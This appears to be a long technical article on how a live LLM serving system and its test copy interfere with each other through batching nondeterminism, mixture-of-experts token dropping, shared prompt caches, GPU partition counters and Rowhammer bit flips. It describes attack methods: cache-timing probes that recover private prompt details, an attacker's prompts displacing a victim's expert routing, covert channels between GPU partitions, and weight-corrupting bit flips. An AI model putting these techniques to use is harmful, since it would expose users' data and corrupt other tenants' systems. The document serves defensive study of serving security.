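The isolated copy therefore needs traffic that resembles a busy live period, with the same overlaps, cancellations and pressure on memory. Replaying the contents of old requests isn't enough if the replay loses the original mix of requests, as it did in Meta's tests. The model can be small, since these faults are in the serving software. GRIEF found its faults with a model that fits easily on one GPU. But the copy's software features must match the live system's, because many of the bugs in KVGuard's catalogue appear only with certain features turned on. Some appear only with a particular family of models.

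An isolated copy is also a good place to run KVGuard, which can find a wrong assignment even if the answers look fine. Cheong and colleagues suggest combining it with a fuzzer such as GRIEF, which would supply the overlapping requests. Of the 37 bugs in their catalogue, 23 show up only in checks of the GPU's block table or the cached data, neither of which GRIEF monitors.

KVGuard made each token take about 3% longer on vLLM and 7% longer on SGLang with a 14-billion-parameter model. With a one-billion-parameter model and long prompts, the time per token rose almost elevenfold in the worst case. A delay that large changes which requests overlap, so the team should repeat the load test with KVGuard turned off. Cheong and colleagues also propose running KVGuard on a small share of live machines, which would catch faults that only real traffic triggers but would slow answers for some users.

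Even a quiet clone can serve as a reference for the live system. If the live model always picks the most likely token, the team can rerun a sample of live requests on the clone, one at a time, and apply GRIEF's test to any answers that differ. A large gap in probability would suggest that something on the busy server had changed the user's answer. Engineers could then try to reproduce the traffic around that request on an isolated machine.

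## How other requests on the machine change a model's answers

Other people's requests can make a server give two different answers to the same prompt, even if its software has no faults, its weights never change and the model always picks the most likely token. They change how many requests the server computes together, which changes the order in which the GPU adds numbers, and that order affects rounding. This explanation comes from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025).

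### From server load to a different sentence

In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits,

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0, but 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

where 1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros. The numbers that a computer can store near 1e20 are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 has no effect, and the subtraction leaves 0. In the second sum, the two large numbers cancel first and the 0.1 survives. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers, whose exact total is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results. Language models usually store numbers in 16 bits, which keep only two or three digits, so their rounding errors are much larger.

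A change in load can lead to a different answer as follows:

1. More people use the service, and the server's batch grows from one request to four.
2. For each request, a kernel (a small program that runs on the GPU) has to add four numbers, a, b, c and d. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORUN*, use this example. With one request, the kernel splits the sum between two processing units so that neither is idle, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, there is enough work to give each unit whole requests, so it computes ((a + b) + c) + d.
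3. The two results can differ in the last digit. If the GPU kept three digits, with a = 123 and the other numbers all 0.4, the first order would give 124 and the second 123.
4. The difference passes through the model's remaining layers and slightly changes the probabilities of the next token. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, imagine a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and a third ingredient, with "eggs" at 0.500 and "butter" at 0.499. A tiny change can put "butter" first.
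5. The model continues from "butter", and everything after it may be different.

A language model server gives the same output every time it processes exactly the same batch of requests. Users can't see or control the other requests in the batch, so to them the answers seem to vary at random. Engineers had often blamed this variation on the GPU's parallel processing, in which thousands of calculations can finish in an unpredictable order. But when Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

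Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with random sampling turned off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

For most tokens, the model's top two candidates are not close to a tie. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under load, with 512 tokens of output each. The first few hundred tokens were typically the same in both runs, and some answers matched throughout. But after the first token that differed, most pairs of answers had almost no matching tokens at the same positions.

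### Steady accuracy, changed answers

In *DETENT*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how load affects models' answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems. They ran SGLang with its standard settings and sent it the problems eight at a time, 64 at a time and all at once. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the wording changed between loads on 790 problems and the final answer changed on 33. For the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the wording changed on 484 and the final answer on 16.

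Overall accuracy barely changed. Qwen scored between 93.7% and 94.0%, and Llama between 94.6% and 94.9%, a range of about four problems for each model. Answers that got better mostly offset those that got worse, so a team that looked only at average scores would see no effect of load. Comparing an exact clone's log with the live system's word by word would also teach the team almost nothing, even though it could turn up differences in 60% of the answers.

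Results from hosted models look worse. Zhao and colleagues cite tests in which the best and worst outcomes of repeated runs with the same settings differed by up to 70%. But a provider can change the model or the hardware without telling its customers, so load may explain only part of the difference.

Even a few changed answers can matter on a safety test, because a model that refuses a harmful request in one batch may comply in another. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) combined four studies of this risk. In the first, three small models answered the same prompts in batches of one to 32. Automatic scoring found a changed result on 0.51% of the safety tests and 0.14% of the ordinary questions. A reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour. Most of the others were scoring errors,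 such as misreading a reworded refusal. This reduced the estimate for safety tests to about 0.16%, although that figure rests on one person's judgement.

The second study covered 15 models and found no general tendency for safety results to change more often than others. Between zero and 2.39% of safety results changed, depending on the model. Changes from complying to refusing outnumbered the reverse by 159 to 81. The models whose wording varied most with batch size also tended to vary most in their refusals, so a team could use a quick comparison of wording to decide which models need closer testing.

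Kadadekar also tested whether the other requests in a batch affected the model's answers. The study found no overall effect, but it could detect only differences of 4.7 percentage points or more, and it could confirm that requests had shared a batch in only 22% of cases. Of the 31 changes that had a clear direction, 28 made the answer less safe. Thirty-one changes are too few to establish a pattern, but a larger study would be worthwhile.

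A rate of 0.16% is large compared with the bounds safety testers hope to establish. Suppose a test copy on an idle machine refuses 3,000 harmful requests in a row, which supports an upper bound of about 0.1% on its failure rate. If batching on the live server reversed another 0.16% of refusals, the live failure rate could be as high as 0.26%.

### Batch-invariant computation and its cost

A batch-invariant kernel adds a request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. In the four-number example, it would always compute (a + b) + (c + d), even when splitting the sum only creates extra work. Attention needs a similar rule for dividing the keys and values among processing units. For 1,000 tokens, a standard kernel might use four pieces of 250 for one batch and a different number of pieces for another. A batch-invariant kernel can always use three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

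With kernels like these, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the kernels were slower. In another test, a server using them took 42 seconds instead of 26 to complete 1,000 requests. vLLM and SGLang now offer batch-invariant modes. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has built batch-invariant kernels for both training and serving its latest family of models, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead as minimal.

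Gond and colleagues object that making one answer repeatable slows down every request in the batch. In their test, SGLang generated 931 tokens a second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, all of them had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to 415 tokens a second. Their system, LLM-42, generates tokens with the fast kernels and then recomputes them in blocks of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order. If a token doesn't match, LLM-42 replaces it and regenerates everything after it. LLM-42 checks only the requests that need repeatable answers, and in the same test it generated 911 tokens a second.

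Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, relies on a weaker property called position invariance. Most fast kernels give a request the same result anywhere in the batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. CoRun therefore processes each prompt alone, then generates text in batches padded with dummy tokens to a fixed size, such as 256.

Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but answers can still vary because the server switches between kernels, or between settings of one kernel, as the batch changes. Detent, from Xin and colleagues, finds the few values that control this choice and fixes them before the server starts, choosing the fastest values for the expected traffic.

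| System | Reported speed | Worst conditions |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-42 | Median response 3% slower than standard SGLang when 2% of requests are repeatable | Most requests need repeatability |
| CoRun | 15% to 324% more throughput than vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Few requests are active, so most of the batch is padding |
| Detent | 4% to 17% more time per token than standard settings | Traffic differs from what the team tuned it for |

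These figures come from different models and measure different things. In Detent's own tests, the built-in modes of vLLM and SGLang took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as standard settings, so Detent removes most of the slowdown. But Detent took up to 4.17 times as long with settings tuned for the wrong kind of traffic as with the right ones. CoRun was slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode when a single request was active and the padded size exceeded 64.

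Xin and colleagues also compared Detent with LLM-42, which they had adapted to a newer version of SGLang. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, Detent made every answer repeatable and added 3.5% to 5.1% to the median response time. LLM-42 took 15% to 20% longer than Detent even when only 2% of requests had to be repeatable, and about four to five times as long when all of them did. LLM-42 was slightly faster in one case, an offline job on long documents in which no more than a fifth of the requests had to be repeatable.

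A mode meant to make results repeatable may not work for every model. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the scores a model gives every possible next token when a prompt runs alone and in various batches. On a Llama model, vLLM's batch-invariant mode gave identical scores in all 296 comparisons. On Google's Gemma3-4B, the scores matched in only 193 or 242, depending on the attention code, and SGLang's mode had similar problems. Many of these differences may be too small to change which token the model picks, but a team should check its own model before relying on the setting.

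The same tests compared reusing cached state with processing the whole prompt again. With the Llama model in standard vLLM, the scores were identical in only three of 14 cases. A test copy that starts with an empty cache can therefore differ slightly from the live system even if every entry in the live cache is correct. Vosti, the serving program that Qin and colleagues built, passed all of these tests, and computer-checked proofs support its guarantee. It is faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but slower than standard vLLM.

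### The dispute over exact repeatability

Thinking Machines Lab regards the variation as a bug. It argues that engineers too easily excuse small numerical differences because language models are "probabilistic" anyway, and that they can miss real errors as a result.

Joshi and colleagues prefer a server that keeps the frequencies of different answers, or at least the answers' meaning, stable rather than one that reproduces every bit. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and a test that records one fixed answer per prompt reveals little about the others. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time under random sampling. A single run has a 99% chance of missing it, while 100 independent samples have a 63% chance of including it.

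This argument is a good reason to test each prompt more than once, but a weaker reason to reject batch invariance. CoRun and Detent can sample from a recorded seed, the starting value for a random number generator. A tester can use 100 seeds to get 100 samples and still reproduce any of them exactly. Rounding is also a poor source of variety, because it changes the answer only at near ties and depends on how busy the server is.

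Gond and colleagues argue that evaluations, safety audits and regression tests need repeatability but most other requests don't. That seems right for a live system and its clone. If both are repeatable, engineers can rule out rounding alone as the reason the two systems' answers differ. With LLM-42, a team could make a small sample of live requests repeatable and replay them on the clone, while other requests still used the fast kernels.

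Making only the copy repeatable is less useful. If the live system uses standard kernels and the copy runs in a batch-invariant mode, the team will get the same test result every time, but for a computation the live system doesn't perform.

### Competition for experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, neighbouring requests can sometimes affect which parts of the model process a token, as well as the rounding. Some layers of such a model contain many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to the few experts it scores highest. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, according to *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* (2026).

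Some software limits how many tokens an expert can take from one batch. In Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, the limit is

limit = round(k × C × N / n)

where N is the number of tokens in the batch, k is the number of experts per token, n is the total number of experts and C is a factor for spare room. Suppose the limit is two, and two requests with two tokens each all prefer the same expert. If the server assigns tokens in order, the first request fills the expert and the second gets no place. The second request's tokens stay in the text. As *CIPHER-MoE* (2026) explains for training, dropping a token in this sense removes only the contribution of the full expert, and any other experts that accepted the token still process it.

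Hayes and colleagues showed that an attacker could use this limit to change someone else's answer. They took Mixtral-8×7B, an open model with eight experts per layer, and limited each expert to 38 of the 96 tokens in a batch. The victim's prompt asked for 1 + 1, and the model's most likely next token was "2", with a probability of about 26%. The attacker controlled the other seven prompts in the batch. After 60 rounds of random changes to these prompts, the attacker's tokens filled all 38 places in one expert and displaced the victim's token, and the most likely answer became "1".

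The attack was demonstrated under favourable conditions. The released version of Mixtral has no such limit, and the attack failed on it. The model's original prediction was also uncertain, with "1" already at a probability of about 20%. The attack failed when C was 2 or more, and when the victim's prompt came first in the batch. If a server did have a tight limit, a test suite might have a similar effect by accident, because hundreds of similar mathematics prompts would probably compete for the same experts as a user's mathematics question.

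Mainstream servers don't appear to drop tokens today. *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which every token goes to its own chosen experts whatever the rest of the batch needs. Operators can relieve crowding by duplicating experts. DeepSeek-V3's 256 experts run on 320 GPUs, and the extra GPUs hold second copies of the busiest experts. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes another approach, used by some developers, of training without a limit on the number of tokens per expert.

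Some more specialised software still limits how many tokens each expert can take. *Efficient Mixture-of-Experts LLM Inference with Apple Silicon NPUs* (2026) describes a system for Apple's AI processors that gives each expert a fixed number of places for tokens. The system drops about 10% to 20% of tokens, in the sense above, and loses about 1% in accuracy. On a personal device, the competing tokens probably all come from the same user.

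Some newer methods deliberately make routing depend on the batch. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (Oncescu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lets a token use experts that the GPU has already loaded for other tokens in the batch, which saves the time needed to load more. With batches of 16, this cut the time spent in the expert layers by 39% for one Qwen3 model and 15% for a larger one, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy. But as with rounding, individual answers can change even when average accuracy stays the same. A test copy that processes a request alone would use different experts from the live system.

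Batch-invariant kernels can't solve this problem, because other requests in the batch change the calculation itself, not just its rounding. Detent's guarantee explicitly assumes that each answer depends mathematically only on its own request. Xin and colleagues point out a similar problem with some 8-bit number formats, which use one scaling factor for the whole batch, so a very large value in one request can make the rounding coarser for all the others. Giving each token its own factor, or fixing the factor in advance, avoids this.

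### A busy live server and an idle copy

If a server processes test and live requests in the same batch, the test can change live answers even when nothing malfunctions. The answers may be just as good on average, but a user can still get a wrong answer to a request that the server would have answered correctly without the test.

A test copy can change the live system's answers even if the two never share a batch. Suppose a live server receives ten requests a second and takes two seconds to answer each, so an average of 20 are in progress. If a test copy on the same GPU slows each answer to three seconds, the average rises to 30. The live server's batches grow by half, which changes the wording of some users' answers.

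Moving the copy to its own machine protects users, but its test results may then not match the live system's behavior. With little traffic, the copy works in small batches, often of one, and uses kernels that the busy live server may rarely use. A prompt that leaves the model nearly tied between two answers can pass on the copy every time and fail on the live system whenever the load is high. Kadadekar therefore recommends running safety tests with the same batch settings and kernels as the live system, and including ordinary questions to show how much of the variation is specific to safety.

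A team can do this without other users' prompts by filling the remaining places in the copy's batch with dummy requests, because most fast kernels are affected by the size of the batch but not by the contents of the other requests. The dummy requests should have realistic lengths, since some attention kernels divide up their work according to the lengths of all the requests in the batch. They would be less suitable for a model with expert limits or batch-aware routing, where the contents of the other requests also affect the answer.

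Reproducing a particular live answer is harder. Other requests start and finish while the server is generating it, so the team would need a record of the batch at every token. For the most important prompts, it is more practical to run each one at several batch sizes, from one up to the live system's maximum, and count the prompt as passed only if it passes at every size.

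## Timing leaks through shared caches and partitioned GPUs

Timing alone can reveal what other programs on the same server are doing, even when the server's software has no faults. If a language model's first token arrives sooner than expected, someone has probably sent the same opening text recently. On one of Nvidia's newer chips, small delays in memory transfers can show which model is running in another part of the GPU. Researchers have measured both effects between unrelated users, and both could also leak information between a live system and its test copy.

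### What a fast first token reveals

Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, ran a seven-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia A100 and measured the time saved by reusing the cached state for a prompt's 2,119-token opening. The first output token arrived after 149.6 milliseconds without the cached state and 32.8 milliseconds with it.

How much this reveals depends on what the observer already knows. Someone who has a copy of a confidential document can check with a single request whether another user recently gave it to the chatbot. Discovering an unknown text is much harder, because with a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, one of vLLM's 16-token blocks can hold about 10^83 different sequences. But if the observer knows everything in the block except an eight-digit account number, there are at most 100 million possibilities.

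Yan and Zhang's *MIRAGE* (2026), unrelated to the earlier paper of that name on stand-in services, reports a test in which the attacker knew the text before a private detail and had to pick the detail's first token from 467 candidates. The attack succeeded 92.4% of the time on a 14-billion-parameter model, 33.4% on an eight-billion one and 6.2% on a 1.8-billion one. Small models process a prompt so quickly that a cache hit saves little time. With only 100 tries, the rate on the largest model was 21.6%, about the share of the list that 100 tries can cover.

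Even a small model can leak information, though. SGLang can give priority to requests that have more text cached, so the order of the replies can reveal which requests those were. A method that used this order found the right token in 68% to 82% of cases, including on the smallest model, when it could try up to 10,000 candidates.

*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) found that the time difference grew with model size and the length of the shared text, and shrank on a faster GPU. Under heavy load it almost disappeared, because requests spent most of their time waiting in queues. A test copy with a shared cache and its own lightly used worker could therefore give a clearer signal than the busy live system.

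Recovering a long text also takes many requests. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists the results of earlier experiments. The most successful one recovered whole prompts 95% of the time but needed 148 to 306 requests per token. At that rate, a 100-token prompt would take at least 14,800 requests, which a rate limit or an alert should catch.

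### Shared accounts and reported cache counts

Many teams send prompts to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic instead of running a model themselves. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) used timing to show that several providers shared prompt caches among all their customers. After the researchers disclosed this in October 2024, at least five providers made changes.

In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts that used the providers directly. Two programs on the same account did share a cache. So did different customers of OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers using its own accounts. One OpenRouter customer's requests hit cache entries created by another every time on Groq and 4.8% of the time on OpenAI.

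Timing did not reliably reveal cache sharing in these tests. Groq's cache hits were slower than its misses in one comparison, and the timing differences on OpenAI were never statistically significant. But both providers report how many input tokens came from the cache, and these counts revealed the sharing. A test copy that logs complete responses therefore records these counts even if it doesn't measure response times.

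*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined five open-source gateways, which forward requests from many users to a provider. None gave each user a separate provider account by default. When two users shared an account, one could detect the other's cached prompts through all five gateways, on both OpenAI and Anthropic. At another provider, two users shared a cache in all five trials when they had the same account and cache label. They shared it in none of the five trials with different accounts and none of the five with different labels.

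In one production service, Sun and colleagues also recovered an eight-word sequence they had planted. Each word was one of four known options, so the sequence contained only 16 bits of information.

OpenAI does not share caches between organisations, but members of the same organisation can access shared caches, according to *Prompt Caching 101* (Jaiswal, 2024). A test project and a live project in one organisation may therefore share a cache unless the team labels the two projects' requests differently. OpenAI now recommends separate labels to help prevent "cache-hit probing across users".

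According to Anthropic's *prompt caching*, each workspace in an organisation has its own cache on Anthropic's own service, its platform on AWS, and Microsoft Foundry. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version, all of an organisation's workspaces share one cache. A team that tests in a separate workspace could lose this separation by moving to either of those two services, without changing any of its code.

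Anthropic normally keeps cached prompts for five minutes after their last use, so a test copy could detect only recent live prompts there. OpenAI keeps them for at least 30 minutes on its newer models and up to 24 hours, and customers can't clear the cache themselves. A team that discovers its test project has been sharing the live cache can change the label for future requests, but it has to wait for the old entries to expire.

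### Separate caches and selective sharing

The simplest defence is to give each user a separate cache. In Yan and Zhang's tests, this cut the success rate of every attack method to 1% or less. But in a speed test with 500 simulated users, separate caches raised the 14-billion-parameter model's median time to the first token by 44% to 46%. Chu and colleagues measured increases of 2.3% to 8.9% for a 13-billion-parameter model and 8.3% to 38.9% for a 70-billion-parameter one. The slowdown depends largely on how much text different users have in common.

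Several systems try to keep most of the sharing:

- SafeKV, from Chu and colleagues, looks for private information and shares only the parts of the cache that seem safe. It achieved up to 2.66 times the throughput of isolation.
- CacheSolidarity watches for suspicious reuse and stops sharing only the text involved. It allowed up to 70% more reuse than separate caches and reduced latency by up to 30%.
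- CachePrune, which Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CACHEPRUNE*, describe, leaves out individual sensitive tokens and shares the rest. The first token arrived up to 4.5 times as fast as without sharing.
- Mirage shares everything but delays its replies when someone tries many different continuations of the same text. A normal user waited about 150 ms for a cached prompt, and an attacker waited 418 ms.

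SafeKV and CachePrune depend on a detector that recognises private text. If it misses a name or an account number, that detail can leak. These detectors are designed mainly to find personal details, so they may miss a confidential plan that contains none, which a company may care about just as much. Mirage and CacheSolidarity detect unusual behaviour instead, but someone who only wants to confirm that one known document is in the cache may need too few requests to trigger them.

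These compromises make sense for a service with thousands of users who don't trust one another. For a live system and its copy, separate caches are better. The company needs only two, so live users can keep sharing one, and most of the extra delay falls on the copy. The live system may still slow down somewhat if the second cache takes memory from the first.

If even this costs too much, the team can share the cache for the public instructions at the start of each prompt and separate everything after them. Sun and colleagues estimate this would raise the cost of a hosted service by only 1.7% to 2.5%. Addagada estimates that when 2,000 of 2,119 tokens are public, it would keep about 93% of the time saved. Partial sharing suits an exact clone better than a retrained candidate, which should not read even the public part of another version's state.

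### Memory counters shared across GPU partitions

In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found that Nvidia's MIG partitions are not fully separate on the GH200, which joins a CPU and a GPU in one module. The partitions still share some of the mechanisms that move data between the CPU and GPU.

The GPU in a GH200 can read the CPU's memory directly, but its own memory is faster. Hardware counters record how often the GPU uses each two-megabyte region of CPU memory. When a count reaches 256, the hardware alerts Nvidia's driver, which moves the 64-kilobyte page the GPU used most recently into GPU memory.

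Information can leak in two ways:

- **Counters:** The whole GPU has only 256 counters, in eight groups of 32. A program that uses many regions can take over a counter that another partition was using. The other partition's count then starts again, and its page moves later than it otherwise would.
- **Driver:** The same driver serves all the partitions. If one tenant gives it a lot of work, another tenant's pages take longer to move.

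Nazaraliyev and colleagues first used the counters as a covert channel, sending data from a program in one partition to a program in another at about 8,500 bits per second, with 1.5% of the bits wrong. At that rate, sending four kilobytes (32,768 bits), or about two pages of plain text, would take about 3.9 seconds. Roughly 490 of those bits would be wrong. If the errors were random flips, the extra data needed to correct them would bring the time to at least 4.3 seconds.

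Using two groups of counters raised the speed to 15,500 bits per second, but it also raised the error rate to about 5%. A channel based on delays in the driver reached 8,100 bits per second with a 4% error rate, but it worked in only about half of the runs.

A side channel needs only one program written for the purpose, because the victim leaks information through its normal work. Nazaraliyev and colleagues recorded delays from one partition while known programs ran elsewhere on the machine, then trained classifiers to recognise the patterns.

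| What the classifier identified | Number of options | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's sample GPU programs | 25 | About 94% |
| Language models | 20 | Up to 94% |
| CPU benchmark programs | 25 | Up to 89% |

The last row matters because this leak can expose a program even if it never uses the GPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise 20 language models on one cloud provider's machine. On another provider's machine, its accuracy was 72%, compared with 5% for random guessing. The classifier relied on the burst of activity while a model loads, so it would probably reveal less about a live model that started days ago.

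They also estimated how many tokens a model had processed, counting both the prompt and the answer, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. The test used 20 prompts on one small model, Google's Gemma 3 1B, which handled one request at a time. The estimates relied on a pattern that appears when the program finishes and releases its memory. A live server keeps running between requests and usually processes several together, so the same accuracy seems unlikely there.

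### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia acknowledged the findings but does not consider them a security issue. It said the side channel reveals only coarse information, and that tenants who don't trust each other don't share NVLink, the connection that carries the data. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answered that the attack doesn't require the victim and attacker to share that physical connection. They say the tenants' work can still interact in the driver on systems with several GH200s.

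Nvidia's first point is fair for the side channels that Nazaraliyev and colleagues measured, which revealed the type of program and the amount of text but none of the words. The researchers suggest that a finer version could estimate, to within 5%, how often a victim used a region of memory. The point is weaker for the covert channel, because a sender can encode any data it has, including the exact words of a prompt. The channel's speed of 8,500 bits per second is a serious failure for a customer who bought a partition to keep a program from passing data to its neighbours.

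Nazaraliyev and colleagues propose dividing the counters among the partitions and isolating each partition's use of the driver. Nvidia's software for virtual GPUs can give each tenant its own driver, but it doesn't support the GH200's type of CPU, and the leak might move to the program that manages the drivers. Existing detectors based on GPU performance counters would probably miss the activity, since each partition has its own performance counters. For now, a team that needs strict separation should put the copy on another machine.

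### From the live system into its test copy

More people may have access to a test copy than to the live system, and the copy may run code that nobody has reviewed. Either could let someone learn about users' prompts through a shared cache. None of these experiments measured a leak from a live system into its own copy. The closest evidence comes from Fahey's tests, where two programs on the same account shared a cache, and from Sun and colleagues' tests, where sharing an account removed the separation between users. A test copy that uses the live system's account is in the same position.

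In a shadow deployment, the copy receives users' prompts anyway, so a timing leak adds little. The leak matters much more if the team has limited the copy to invented prompts or to records with the names removed. Pennas and colleagues ran an automatic detector on three collections of chatbot conversations and found personal information in 19% to 27% of prompts. Someone with access to the copy could use the live cache to check a guess about such a detail in a real prompt. This would be easier if the cache omitted salts, as Song and colleagues found in some cases.

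A covert channel is a much smaller risk, because an ordinary test has no program at either end that uses it on purpose. One exception is a malicious software package. A copy normally runs the same packages as the live system, so installing it could put a sender in one and a receiver in the other. If the copy had internet access and the live system didn't, the package could pass users' data to the copy over the covert channel and send it out from there. This would require a targeted attack, and an attacker who got that far might find an easier route, such as a shared disk or database.

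Shared counters can slow down a copy even when no one is spying. If the live system takes over the counters that the copy was using, the copy's data may stay longer in the slower CPU memory, and the team might blame the new code for the slowdown. This applies only if the copy keeps some of its data in CPU memory and relies on the GH200 to move it.

### When a leak changes the test

If an engineer learns from the copy that a user sent a particular document, the user has lost some privacy, but the test may still be valid. The leak becomes an integrity problem when the test's results, or the settings the team chooses based on them, depend on live data that the copy should not have seen.

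Suppose a team wants to reduce the cost of its chatbot's standing instructions. The live version has 2,000 tokens and a new version has 1,600. On most of OpenAI's recent models, a token costs 1.25 times the normal price when the cache first stores it and 0.1 times when a later request reads it. The test copy uses the live system's account and tries each version once:

- The live version is already in the cache, so it costs the same as 2,000 × 0.1 = 200 normal tokens.
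- The new version is not, so it costs the same as 1,600 × 1.25 = 2,000.

The new version looks ten times as expensive, so an automatic tuning program would reject it. In regular use, though, it would cost the equivalent of 160 tokens per request, 20% less than the live version. With a separate cache, the first request would have cost the equivalent of 2,500 tokens for the live version and 2,000 for the new one, and the program would have correctly chosen the new one. Live traffic determined the result even though nobody at the company read a user's prompt.

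Cached state can distort speed measurements in the same way. Addagada's 149.6 ms was supposed to be the time without any cached state. If half the requests in that test had found a cached copy, the average would have been 91.2 ms. Addagada therefore accepted the measurement only if the server's records showed a hit rate below 5%, which limits the error to about 4% with the times above.

Live traffic can also affect a program trained on the copy's logs, such as one that predicts which prompts need a faster machine. Prompts that live users sent recently would have short response times, so the program could learn which topics were popular that day instead of which prompts take a lot of work. It would then predict poorly when the topics changed, and the team might not realise that live data had affected the training.

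The answers themselves are less likely to change if both systems run the same version of the model. Anthropic says its cache does not change responses, although reusing cached state in vLLM can slightly change the rounding. To find out whether a result depends on the live system, the team can repeat the test with the same prompts and a separate cache label, letting the new cache fill first if the copy is meant to represent normal use. If the speed, cost or choice of settings then changes by more than the usual variation between runs, the first result depended partly on live users' requests.

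## Bit flips in shared GPU memory

On some GPUs, a program can change another program's data without permission to write to it. This effect, known as Rowhammer, is more serious for a live system than a timing leak, which reveals information but leaves the data intact. A program running beside the live model could damage the model's weights.

### How heavy use of one row changes another

DRAM, the main type of memory in computers and GPUs, stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The cells form rows of one or two kilobytes, and the chip has to open a whole row to read anything in it. The charge slowly leaks, so the chip regularly refreshes every row, about once every 22 milliseconds on Nvidia's A6000 workstation card.

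Opening a row of memory cells slightly disturbs the charge in the rows around it. If a program opens the same row often enough between two refreshes, a bit in a nearby row can flip, and the next refresh preserves the wrong value. The number of openings needed has fallen as manufacturers have packed cells closer together. *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) cites about 139,000 for an older type of computer memory, 10,000 for its successor and as few as 4,800 for a low-power type.

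Two programs' data can sit in neighbouring rows of the same chip despite the operating system's memory protection. Modern memory chips monitor for heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early, but researchers have repeatedly bypassed this defence.

### From 0.5 to 32,768

The damage depends on which bit flips. A common 16-bit format uses one bit for the sign s, five for the exponent e and ten for the digits m. For ordinary values, the number is

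(−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

For a weight of 0.5, s is 0, e is 14 and m is 0. In binary, 14 is 01110. If the first of these five bits flips, the exponent becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2^15 = 32,768. Other flips do much less:

| Bit that flips | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| Second exponent bit | About 0.002 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Highest digit bit | 0.75 |
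| Lowest digit bit | About 0.5005 |

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the total is normally between −10 and 10. If the input to the damaged weight is 0.3, that product rises from 0.15 to about 9,830, and the other inputs have almost no effect on the total. If the input is 2 or more, the product exceeds the largest number the format can hold and becomes infinity. The error then passes to later layers. Many image models also apply the same weight at every position in the picture, which spreads the error further.

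Most other flips change one product among millions by a small amount. Even reducing a weight from 0.5 to 0.002 only removes one connection, which a large network can usually tolerate. The top exponent bit is dangerous because it is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, which includes nearly all the weights in a typical model, and flipping it usually multiplies the weight by 65,536. A weight of 0.001 would become about 66, which may do less harm than 32,768 but is still far outside the normal range.

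### Eight flips on an A6000

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar's *GPUHammer* (2025) reports the first Rowhammer bit flips in the memory of a discrete graphics card. Their tests on an A6000 with error correction turned off produced eight flips across four memory banks (independently operated sections of a memory chip), with at least one in each bank.

They then tried four of these flips on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Two of the flips landed on the top exponent bit. ResNet50's accuracy, for example, fell from 80.26% to 0.08% with one of them and to 0.02% with the other. Random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories would score 0.1%. The other two flips landed on digit bits, and none of the five models lost more than 0.08 percentage points of accuracy.

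These figures are the worst of 50 attempts, each of which damaged a different weight, so they don't show what a typical flip in the top exponent bit would do. But with one of the two harmful flips, eight attempts were enough to remove more than 99% of the models' accuracy on average. None of the flips could reach the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, though Lin and colleagues expect that a longer search would find some that could.

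### GPUThor and error-correcting memory

Nvidia's main advice after GPUHammer was to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits with the data. On these cards, one byte of check bits seems to protect each 16 bytes of data. The hardware can correct one flipped bit in those 16 bytes, and it can detect two but not repair them. Three flips can look like a single flip in a different bit, in which case the hardware flips that fourth bit too and reports the error as corrected.

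Two further attacks in 2026 caused more damage on cards without ECC. Hu and colleagues tested 25 GPUs and found that nearly all the A6000 cards were vulnerable. They also flipped bits in the GPU's page tables, which map a program's addresses to physical memory locations, and so gave an ordinary program access to all the memory of the GPU and the host computer. The other attack, GPUBreach, also used page tables to take control of the host. ECC still stopped both attacks, because flips were too rare for two or three to fall close together.

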